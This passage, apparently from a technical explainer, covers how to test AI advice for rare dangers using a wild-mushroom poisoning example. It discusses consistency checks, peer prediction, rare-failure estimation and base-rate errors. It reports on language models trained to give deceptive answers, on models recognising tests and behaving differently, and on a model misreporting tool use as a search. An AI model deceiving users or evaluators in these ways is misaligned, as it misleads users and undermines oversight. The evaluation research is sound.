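| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Play the engine's own recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | Under 0.01% |

The large contradictions were so rare that a test of a few hundred positions would probably have found none. Letting the engine search eight times as many positions before rating each board reduced the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that repeatedly altered boards to make the contradictions worse found up to nine times as many large contradictions as random sampling did, though fewer small ones. This kind of search can find rare, severe failures, but it can't show how often they occur in normal use.

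The forecasting tests used GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which were probably worse forecasters than people. The probabilities a model gives for an event and its opposite should add up to 100%. GPT-4's total was off by more than 20 percentage points in 11% of pairs, compared with 53% for GPT-3.5-turbo. On a harder check based on Bayes' rule, GPT-4 had strong violations in 59% of cases, compared with 69% for GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers told GPT-4 to also consider the opposite question, its failure rate on the first check fell from 11% to 3%, but its rate of strong violations when a question was reworded rose from 12.5% to 17%. Passing one check is therefore weak evidence that a model would pass another.

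A test on bail decisions is the closest to the mushroom example. Researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects, along with versions altered to be better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on the worse one.

They also tested an older model that predicts whether a court case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact seldom changed the prediction, but rewording the fact with the most weight in the model flipped half of its "no violation" predictions. A tester with limited time should therefore vary the facts most likely to drive the decision, such as the delay before vomiting.

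All these language models are now obsolete, so their failure rates say little about current ones.

### Whether consistent forecasters are accurate

A consistency score would be more useful if it predicted accuracy. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does, using ten checks and questions about events whose outcomes had since become known.

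They measured a contradiction by how much money someone could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two candidates a 60% chance of winning, although only one can win. Someone who sells a $1 bet on each candidate at those prices collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, so a profit of at least 20 cents is certain. The researchers' *arbitrage* measure is the largest profit that a trader could guarantee, under a pricing rule that makes errors near 0% and 100% more expensive. If the forecaster gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, the violation is:

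V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

If two probabilities should add up to 100%, giving 50% and 60% produces a violation of 0.010, which the researchers used as the threshold for failing a check. Giving 89% and 1% produces a violation of 0.057, more than five times as large, although both pairs miss 100% by ten points. Penalizing the second pair more heavily suits rare dangers, where confusing 1% with 11% is usually worse than confusing 50% with 60%.

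The researchers then compared each forecaster's violations with its *Brier score*, the average squared error of its forecasts. They used 242 questions from prediction markets and 1,000 generated from news articles. A correlation near 1 means less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check | Correlation, market questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A happens) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
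| Joint event compared with its parts | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Event and its opposite sum to one | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Reworded question gets the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The models' error rates on a general-knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores, so the combined arbitrage measure predicted those scores only slightly better than the exam did. A second measure of violation, based on statistical testing, had higher combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. But there were few forecasters, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The results give some support for using consistency to compare models, but much less for using it to decide whether to trust a particular answer.

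The test in *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) provides evidence about particular answers. An evaluator asks a model for a probability directly, then for the probabilities needed to calculate it. In the mushroom example, a model might put the chance of liver damage at 10%. Asked separately, it might give a 30% chance that the mushroom was a death cap, a 60% chance of liver damage if it was, and a 1% chance if it wasn't. These invented answers imply 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.01, or about 19%, nearly twice the direct answer.

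Potash compared seven models on 95 items with known probabilities. On average, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct and calculated answers differed by 1.5 percentage points and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Several other models had much larger gaps. Within every model, items with larger gaps tended to have larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

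Which answer was more accurate depended on the model. When Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct and calculated answers conflicted badly, the calculated one was closer to the truth 64% of the time. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answer was usually closer.

Nearly all the models passed simple checks, such as whether probabilities sum to one, possibly because each prompt contained all the evidence. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on real events that it had to research on the web. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite typically added up to about 22 points above or below 100%. GPT-5.1 is also an older model, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the task. Someone asking about wild mushrooms rarely supplies all the evidence, so current models may fail even the simple checks on such questions.

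### Scoring answers by what they predict

*Peer prediction* compares answers from several respondents instead of several answers from one. Current methods build partly on the *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and the method rewards answers that are more common than predicted.

Suppose one expert on a panel of five suspects death cap poisoning, and the other four say "stomach bug", which would win a majority vote. On average, the panel expected only 10% to suspect a death cap and 90% to say "stomach bug". The death cap answer earns a high score because it is twice as common as predicted. "Stomach bug" scores lower because only 80% chose it.

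Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to language models:

1. Several models answer the same question.
2. One answer becomes the *source*, which the method will score, and another becomes the *target*.
3. A separate model, the *expert*, estimates how likely the target's answer is without seeing the source's answer.
4. The expert reads the source's answer and estimates the probability again.
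5. The source earns the increase in the logarithm of that probability.
6. The procedure repeats with other sources, targets and experts, and each model's score is its average as a source.

For one round, the score is:

score = ln P(target's answer, given source's answer) − ln P(target's answer)

Suppose the target's answer is "go to hospital now", and the expert first gives it a probability of 20%. After reading a source that explains why the ten-hour delay is dangerous, the expert raises this to 60%, and the source earns ln(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1. Another source blames a stomach bug, the probability falls to 10%, and that source earns ln(0.1/0.2), or about −0.7. The expert never has to know what the person should do. (These numbers are invented, and a real answer of several hundred words would have a tiny probability.)

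The idea is that a well-informed answer helps predict both good answers and the mistakes others will make. The researchers prove that if all the models start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, none can gain by lying while the others are honest. If their beliefs differ, this still holds approximately for a large enough group drawn from the same population.

They tested the method on about 37,000 questions with models of 135 million to 405 billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In one experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to give answers with high peer prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Retraining with scores from an ordinary model grader worked less well, even when the grader had 7 billion parameters.

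The boldest claim is that peer prediction resists deception better as the expert gets weaker relative to the models it helps to score. Ordinary model graders did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times the expert's size. The proposed explanation is that a weak expert can't solve the problem alone, so it relies more on the source, and a misleading source harms its prediction more.

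In the detailed results, the expert's size relative to the competitors clearly isn't the only thing that matters. When the competitors were honest and deceptive versions of the same 3-billion-parameter model, an expert with 360 million parameters scored the honest version higher on 80% of questions. When the competitors had 7 billion parameters, a 3-billion-parameter expert did so on only 44% of questions, and a 7-billion-parameter expert did so on 74%.

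The method also works much better in some subjects than in others. Across areas of mathematics, physics and biology, the correlation between average score and accuracy was at least 0.75. It was about zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores were associated with lower accuracy. Emergency advice depends on both reasoning and factual knowledge, so a tester would first need to try the method on similar questions with known answers.

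It can also fail when many of the models are deceptive. With four competitors and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least half of the competitors were deceptive. The proofs don't cover models that collude.

Shared mistakes are probably a greater danger for advice on rare situations. The proofs show that a model does best by reporting what it believes, but its belief may be false. If most models have wrongly learned that mushroom poisoning is over when the vomiting stops, an answer that repeats this mistake may predict the other models' answers very well.

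### A model can be consistently wrong

The main objection to consistency checks is that a model can pass them with bad advice. A model that told everyone to stay at home would pass a check that adding a danger sign never lowers the urgency of the advice. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always says 50% passes several of their checks, including those for rewording and for opposite events.

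One response is to use more kinds of checks. The 50% forecaster fails the check for conditional probabilities, because the probability of A times the probability of B given A should equal the probability of both, and 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25. Paleka and colleagues expect a wide range of checks to be hard to pass without a coherent picture of the world. This is reasonable, but a coherent picture can still be false. A model that has never learned about the apparent recovery could give perfectly consistent probabilities for a stomach bug.

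Consistent forecasters have also tended to be more accurate, but this relationship can break down when developers aim for consistency directly. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a forecaster's answers to remove contradictions and found no reliable gain in accuracy. Yuan and colleagues adjusted GPT-5.1's forecasts in several ways.

| Method | Change in contradictions | Change in Brier score (lower is better) |
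|---|---|---|
| Move the forecasts to the nearest consistent set | −100% | −2.8% |
| Ask a language model to reconcile them, without special training | −100% | +4.0% |
| Train a model to reconcile them using the reasoning behind each | −82% to −90% | −9.3% |

Two methods removed every contradiction, but one barely improved accuracy and the other made it worse. The method that left some contradictions gave the most accurate forecasts, and most of its advantage disappeared when the researchers withheld the reasoning.

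Their election example shows why. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, and the smallest correction sets both forecasts to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the correction makes the first forecast wrong when it had been right.

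The most practical remedy is to add a few cases whose answers nobody disputes. A model that sends everyone home will fail on someone whose skin has turned yellow two days after eating wild mushrooms, and one that sends everyone to hospital will fail on someone who feels slightly full after eating supermarket mushrooms. These cases catch a model that gives everyone the same answer, but not subtler errors that its answers to related questions share.

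This check can therefore show that some answers are wrong, but not that any are right. Suppose a tester sends 60 pairs of mushroom messages, and in nine pairs the danger sign clearly lowers the urgency of the advice. If the toxicologists were right about the signs, at least nine of the 120 answers (7.5%) are wrong. If no pair fails, the number of wrong answers could still be anything from 0 to 120.

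Repeating each message helps explain a failure. Potash asked some questions in three wordings and found that part of the inconsistency was random variation, which averaging several answers would reduce. The rest persisted however the question was worded. Both kinds of inconsistency matter to someone who asks once and acts on the reply, but a developer would need to fix them differently.

The contradictory pairs are also a good use of an expert panel's limited time, because each pair contains at least one error and the panel can work out which answer is wrong and why.

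## Estimating how often rare failures occur

Consistency checks can show that a model sometimes gives bad advice, but not how often people will receive it. The testable claim for the mushroom example set a 1% limit on critical errors, such as advising the person to stay home. Checking that limit means estimating the error rate, and the lower the limit, the more answers the tester has to mark.

### What a clean test can show

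The simplest method is to draw cases at random and count the failures. Suppose the model passes all n of them. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. So 300 trials without a failure support a claim that the rate is under 1%, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester would then need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim. Variants of one case provide less evidence than separate cases.

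Measuring a failure rate precisely takes more runs than putting an upper limit on it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million would take about 10 million runs.

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. The usual target for flight-critical software in airliners was no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that testing alone could never show that software met this target, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. They also showed that someone who starts with no opinion about a system's reliability, and then sees it run for a certain time without failing, should give it only an even chance of running that long again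 without a failure.

By the same reasoning, a model that has given 30,000 clean answers has about an even chance of giving another 30,000, but only about a 3% chance of giving a million (30,000 / 1,030,000). Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as experience with earlier systems and proofs that a program is correct, and concluded that it could help but not close so large a gap. Testers of language models have even less of this evidence, because they can't prove a model correct by reading its rules.

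Advice on mushrooms doesn't need one-in-a-billion reliability, but a model that answered 10 million health questions a day (an invented figure) and failed dangerously on 1 in 10,000 would give 1,000 dangerous answers a day.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer can get a large and realistic sample by reusing conversations that people have already had with an older model. OpenAI published a study of this method, *deployment simulation*, in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

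1. Take a random sample of recent conversations and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use another model to grade the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use.
4. After the release, grade real replies in the same way and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

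For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before they saw the results. They registered the first set on 6 March, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team saw the outcomes. These final forecasts came too late for the developer to use in deciding whether to release the model.

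The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One estimated rates from "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other used the previous model's rates as its estimates.

| What the researchers compared | Simulation | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of change for disallowed content, all releases, where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold | Right in 12 of 13 | Challenging prompts: right in 7 of 13 |
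| GPT-5.4 rates for disallowed content | Closer in 6 of 9 | Challenging prompts: closer in 3 of 9 |
| GPT-5.4 rates, all categories | Closer in 11 of 20 | Previous rate: closer in 9 of 20 |
| The same, where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold | Closer in 8 of 11 | Previous rate: closer in 3 of 11 |
| The same, where the rate changed less | Closer in 3 of 9 | Previous rate: closer in 6 of 9 |

The simulation was good at predicting whether misbehaviour would become more or less common, which the assumption of no change can't do. But its average score for predicting rates was no better than that assumption's. Its result for rates that changed a lot is less impressive than it looks, because assuming no change is bound to do badly there, and a developer can't know in advance which rates will change. Its lead over challenging prompts is also uncertain. The lead was not statistically significant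 with the March forecasts, and Williams and colleagues say the final result, which includes corrections they made after seeing the outcomes, should not count as confirmation.

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, the forecast might be 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

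The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations, so any remaining error had to come from the simulation and not from a change in what users asked. They found that the simulation caused most of the largest errors, and that the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold if the simulation had been perfect. That is encouraging for future versions, but a 21-fold underestimate is a serious problem for anyone relying on the current one. A model that looks up poison centres or weather alerts would be hard to simulate for the same reason, since the replay has to imitate what its tools would have returned.

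Replaying real conversations does seem to solve the problem of *evaluation awareness*, in which a model recognises a test and may behave better than it would with real users. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the conversations in each group of conventional tests. Obvious features, such as exam-style questions, often made the conventional tests recognisable. A tidy vignette about a mushroom eater may also be recognisable as a test, so testers should write the message as a sick person might type it.

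According to OpenAI, the method can't measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. This is close to the limit that the 3/n rule gives for the roughly 700,000 GPT-5.4 replies in the sample. The threshold for discovering an unknown kind of misbehaviour is higher, about 1 in 35,000, because the researchers assumed that their automated search would detect a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times.

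A rate per message can also be the wrong figure for rare situations. Suppose one message in a million comes from someone who is ill after eating wild mushrooms, and the model gives dangerous advice to 5% of these people (invented figures). Dangerous mushroom advice then occurs in 1 in 20 million messages, far below the floor, and a sample of 700,000 messages has about an even chance of containing no mushroom case. But the people who ask face a 1 in 20 risk. A tester who wants to measure that risk should first find the mushroom messages, then report the failure rate among those alone.

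Outsiders can't replay private conversations, but Williams and colleagues also tried replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, which is still low enough to tell common problems from rare ones.

### Rare questions and rare answers

A model with a 1% failure rate may fail every time on one message in 100, or it may fail once in every 100 attempts at any message. If the tester grades only one answer per message, both kinds of model get the same score. To distinguish them, the tester has to grade repeated answers to the same message.

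*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) reports results from 5,694 safety-test prompts given to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small and now dated model. With five answers per prompt, 7.50% of answers were unsafe, and 771 prompts produced at least one unsafe answer. With 150 answers per prompt, the share of unsafe answers barely changed, at 7.54%, but 1,554 prompts produced at least one.

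The same formula as before explains why. A prompt that fails 2% of the time has a 90% chance of passing five trials (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90), but only about a 5% chance of passing 150. Five answers per prompt were enough to estimate the average, but not to find the dangerous prompts. Some of the newly found prompts may also reflect mistakes by the automated grader, which agreed with one of the researchers on only 80% of 200 checked answers.

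Repeating every prompt 150 times is expensive, so the researchers tested whether they could predict which apparently safe prompts would fail later. They trained a simple classifier on the first five answers and used it to rank the 4,923 prompts that had not yet failed. The top 10% contained 25% of the prompts that later failed. Ranking prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed worked almost as well. If a model even once advises someone who has eaten a mushroom to wait, the tester should therefore repeat similar messages first, even if those messages have passed so far.

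### Testing failure-prone inputs more often

When failures cluster in certain inputs, a tester can sample those inputs more often and then correct for having done so. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. Each failure gets a weight equal to the input's probability in normal use, P, divided by its probability in the test, Q:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × sum of P/Q over all failures

Suppose 2% of mushroom messages come from people who have stopped vomiting, and the tester suspects that the model gives them bad advice. Instead of drawing 1,000 messages at random, which would include about 20 from this group, she draws 500 from it and 500 from everyone else. A failure in the first 500 then has a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and a failure in the other 500 has a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. If the model fails 100 times in the first group and never in the second, the estimated rate is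 100 × 0.04 / 1,000, or 0.4%. (All these figures are invented.)

The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the tester guessed where the model fails. One failure among the other 500 messages would count as much as 49 in the suspected group and raise the estimate to about 0.6%. If the model has a weakness the tester hasn't thought of, such as with illness that starts unusually early, the test may easily miss it.

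Kim and colleagues used a program to find the inputs most prone to failure. They took nine school mathematics problems and generated about 100,000 variants of each by changing names and numbers. The program first sampled all variants equally, then in each new round favored the values that had appeared in failures. After ten rounds, it mixed in some equal sampling so that every variant had a chance of being selected.

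Failures did cluster; in one problem, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, involved the fraction 2/7. In the best case, plain sampling needed 156 times as many runs as the method for an equally precise estimate. In most settings the method needed less than half as many runs as plain sampling, though the gain was far smaller than in the best case, and in a few settings there was no gain.

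The 156-fold gain came from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, where the majority vote of 16 answers counted as the model's answer. With a vote of four answers on the same problem, there was almost no gain (1.06-fold). Voting removes random slips and leaves the errors that a model makes consistently, which are easier to target. People who ask for advice usually act on a single answer, so a tester should expect a smaller gain. The researchers also knew the right answer to every problem and the probability of every variant, and they tested only small models.

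A similar technique works for rare answers to a single question. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sample from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then reweight the results to estimate how often the original would give them. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly asking the original model. The technique requires access to the model's internals, so outside testers can't apply it to most commercial chatbots.

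### Climbing through levels of severity

A tester who doesn't know where the failures are can approach them gradually, by finding mildly bad answers first and searching near those for worse ones. This is *subset simulation*, which engineers developed to estimate the chance that a structure fails. It replaces one tiny probability with a product of larger ones. If each of three steps keeps the worst tenth of the answers, and 30% of the final group reach the level of severity that counts as failure, the failure rate is:

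0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.1³ × 0.3 = 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply this to language models with a method called RareTrap:

1. Send the model 1,000 random prompts and rank the answers by severity.
2. Keep the 100 prompts with the worst answers.
3. Make small random changes to these prompts, accepting a change only if the new answer is still at least as bad as the cut-off, until there are 1,000 prompts again.
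4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least a tenth of the group reaches the target severity, then multiply the probabilities.

The tests on commercial models measured severity by the length of the answer, because runaway answers waste computing power. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a high reasoning setting, the longest tenth of answers in the first group had at least 878 tokens (words or parts of words). The next two cut-offs were 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of the fourth group reached the target of 20,000. The estimate was therefore 0.1³ × 0.335, or 3.35 in 10,000. It took 3,700 prompts, and plain sampling with the same number would have found only about one such answer.

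The researchers compared the estimates with plain sampling in four settings, and the two agreed in most runs. The researchers don't claim the same accuracy for much rarer events, which they had no practical way to check.

Eshra and colleagues generated the prompts from random numbers rather than taking them from users. Each prompt was a string of 40 tokens from a small language model's vocabulary, and the method was designed so that a slight change in the numbers would produce a related string. Replacing the small model with another changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. For example, the estimated rate of overlong answers for Nemotron Nano 9B was 55% with one vocabulary and 0.9% with another. The researchers state that their figures are controlled measures for comparing models and do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in deployment.

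Adapting the method to advice would also require a finer measure of severity than testers normally use. Length can take thousands of values, but the urgency of mushroom advice might have only four: go now, go today, go this week, or stay at home. Most answers would tie, and the researchers warn that ties can bias the result. A tester could ask each question 100 times and use the share of "stay at home" answers as the measure, but this would take 100 times as many queries. Even then, the method could miss failures that have no milder version among the answers to similar messages. For example, a model might confidently tell someone that a death cap is edible without giving even slightly too casual answers to similar messages.

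### Extrapolating from the worst cases

The third approach estimates risks in a large deployment from a small sample in which nothing has gone wrong. A message that got a safe answer can still have a small chance of getting a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this chance for every message in the sample, then examine how the highest values grow as the sample gets larger.

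Let Q(n) be the failure probability that only one message in n exceeds. The researchers found that for large n it approximately follows a power law:

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

C and k are constants, which they fit to the ten riskiest messages in the sample. Two points are enough for an invented example, in which one mushroom message in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of a "stay at home" answer and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. Between these points, −ln Q falls by one third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in messages, the forecasts are as follows.

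| Messages | −ln Q(n) | Failure probability of the riskiest message |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% (forecast) |

So even if all 1,000 messages received safe answers the first time, the tester would have a warning that more dangerous ones probably exist.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The paper also reports 72% for this measure, apparently across all the sample sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample instead of its extremes. This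 improvement is useful for safety because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance.

A factor of ten is still a wide margin. It could be the difference between a 1% and a 10% chance of a dangerous answer. The fit also depends on only ten messages, so a different sample might give a noticeably different forecast.

The forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as those the model will receive later. This was true in these experiments because one model wrote all the queries and the researchers divided them into samples. But real users change what they ask as models improve, and a mild autumn can bring a different mix of mushrooms and symptoms. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate directly. Bad advice can take many forms, so a tester would have to generate many answers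 to each query and have someone grade them.

### When there is nothing to sample from

Each of these methods needs a set of situations with known or assumed probabilities, and a way to recognise failure.

| Study | Where the situations came from | What counted as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Recent ChatGPT conversations | A model grader's verdict for each category |
| Kim and colleagues | Variants of mathematics problems, all equally likely | A wrong answer to a problem with a known solution |
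| Eshra and colleagues | Random strings of tokens | An overlong or repetitive answer |
| Jones and colleagues | Requests and instructions written by a model | Mostly a particular sentence, keyword or choice |

None of them had to decide whether advice on an uncertain situation was right. For the mushroom case, toxicologists could at least define some failures in advance, and poison centres' records would give a rough idea of who asks and when. For an accident like the one at Fukushima, nobody has a collection of earlier messages to draw from, and experts may still disagree years later about which evacuation advice was wrong. A tester can write 300 scenarios for such an event and find no failures, but the 3/n rule can't then be used to estimate the risk of failure in the next real accident, because the tester's scenarios, however many there are, are not a random sample of future accidents.

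Testers can still report how often the model fails in each kind of situation, without claiming to know how common each kind is. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice to 20% of mushroom eaters who have stopped vomiting and to 0.1% of those who haven't (invented figures). If 2% of the people who ask have stopped vomiting, the overall failure rate is about 0.5%, which meets the 1% limit. If 30% have stopped, it is about 6%. Publishing both rates lets readers apply their own estimate of the share who have stopped vomiting, and shows them that the safety claim depends on that share.

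## Base-rate errors in the advice, the score and the grader

How worried the mushroom eater should be depends partly on how common amatoxin poisoning is. Most people who fall ill after eating wild mushrooms don't have it, so even if symptoms start ten hours after the meal, a harmless cause may still be more likely. A model can get this wrong when it gives advice, and testers can make the same mistake when they turn results into a score or rely on an automated grader to find dangerous answers.

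### Bayes' rule in counts

Suppose 1,000 people call a poison centre after eating wild mushrooms, and 10 of them have amatoxin poisoning. Late vomiting, which starts at least six hours after the meal, occurs in 90% of those 10 and 5% of the others. These figures are invented, as are any mushroom figures below without a source.

| | Poisoned | Not poisoned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late vomiting | 9 | about 50 | about 59 |
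| No late vomiting | 1 | about 940 | about 941 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Of the 59 or so callers with late vomiting, 9 have the poisoning, or about 15%. Bayes' rule gives the same result as a formula:

P(poisoned, given late vomiting) = (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15

Late vomiting is strong evidence of poisoning because it is 18 times as common among poisoned callers as among the others (0.9 / 0.05). This *likelihood ratio* multiplies the odds of poisoning, here from 1:99 to 18:99. The risk stays well below 50% because so few callers are poisoned.

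*CogBias* (2026), which measures base-rate errors in language models, traces the research to Kahneman and Tversky, who showed in 1973 that people tend to judge a case by how typical it looks instead of using base rates. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage reported in 1995 that people make fewer of these errors when they see *natural frequencies*, which are counts like those in the table.

Doctors also make base-rate errors. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of a breast cancer test with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. If 1% of the women tested have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it, but physicians sometimes answer 80%, which is the test's sensitivity. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* found some neglect of base rates in many surgeons' answers. Testers should therefore calculate the reference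 probability where they can, and have the expert panel check the figures used.

### Why hospital can still be right

A 15% risk doesn't settle what the caller should do. That also depends on how much worse it is to miss a poisoning than to make a needless trip to hospital. Suppose it is 100 times as bad. If p is the chance of poisoning, going to hospital is the better choice when:

100 × p > 1 × (1 − p), which gives p > 1/101, or about 1%

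Sending all 59 callers with late vomiting to hospital causes about 50 needless visits but catches nine poisonings, and missing those nine would be as bad as 900 needless visits. The right advice from a model can therefore be that death cap poisoning is unlikely but the caller should still go to hospital now.

The ratio of 100 is a value judgement, and changing it can change the advice. Among callers without late vomiting, about 1 in 940 has the poisoning. On these figures, staying at home is the better choice at a ratio of 100, but going to hospital is slightly better at 1,000. The tester and the panel should agree on a ratio before they see any answers.

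It also makes sense to mark the probability and the action separately.

| Answer to a caller with late vomiting | Probability | Action |
|---|---|---|
| "This is almost certainly death cap poisoning. Go to hospital now." | Wrong | Right |
| "This probably isn't death cap poisoning, but the risk is high enough that you should go to hospital now." | Right | Right |
| "There's about a 15% chance of death cap poisoning, so rest and see how you feel." | Right | Wrong |
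| "Death cap poisoning is extremely rare, so you can rule it out. Rest at home." | Wrong | Wrong |

Saying "almost certainly" ignores the base rate. This does little harm here, because the caller should go to hospital anyway. But a model that reasons this way would also alarm someone who started vomiting ten hours after eating supermarket mushrooms. If that person's risk of amatoxin poisoning were 1 in 100,000 before counting the late vomiting, the late vomiting would raise it to only about 0.02%, far below the threshold.

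The last answer makes the opposite mistake. It starts from a true statement about how rare the poisoning is, but doesn't account for the ten-hour delay or the harm of missing a case.

Some evidence suggests that language models are prone to this second mistake. *MoBayes* (2026) divided 49 diseases into three groups by how common they are. It compared GPT-5.4 working alone with a system in which a separate program calculates the probabilities. GPT-5.4 did much worse on the rare diseases, even though it declined to diagnose more of those cases. The other system did about equally well on all three groups. *MoBayes* attributes GPT-5.4's weaker results on rare diseases to its training text, which mentions common diseases more often.

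That is plausible, but low accuracy on rare diseases doesn't prove a base-rate error. In the invented example, a perfect reasoner who had to name the more likely explanation would say "not amatoxins" for every caller with late vomiting. That answer would be right 85% of the time and miss all nine poisonings. A test should therefore include questions about which dangerous causes remain possible, as well as which cause is most likely.

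### Varying the base rate

A tester can check whether a model uses base rates by changing only the stated base rate between versions of a message. Each version of the mushroom message would give the share of similar callers who have amatoxin poisoning, and how often late vomiting occurs with and without it. The tester then compares the model's probabilities with those calculated from these figures.

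| Stated base rate | Calculated risk | Answer that ignores the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 95% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 95% |

At a base rate of 1 in 2, ignoring the base rate gives the right answer, so a test for this error needs more extreme base rates. *DIAG* (2026), which presents a method for training models in mathematics, includes a problem in which one machine makes 60% of a factory's items and another makes 40%, with defect rates of 5% and 3%. Asked for the chance that a defective item came from the first machine, a model ignored the production shares and answered 5/8, or 62.5%. The right answer is 5/7, or about 71%, so the error looks small. But if the first machine makes only 1% of the items, the same shortcut gives 62.5% when the right answer is 1.66%.

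The model had also checked that its two probabilities, 5/8 and 3/8, add up to one. They would do so whatever the production shares, so this check can't detect the error.

The tester should ask for advice as well as a probability. With a threshold of about 1%, the model should recommend hospital in every row of the table except the first, even though the risk in the other rows ranges from 1.8% to 95%.

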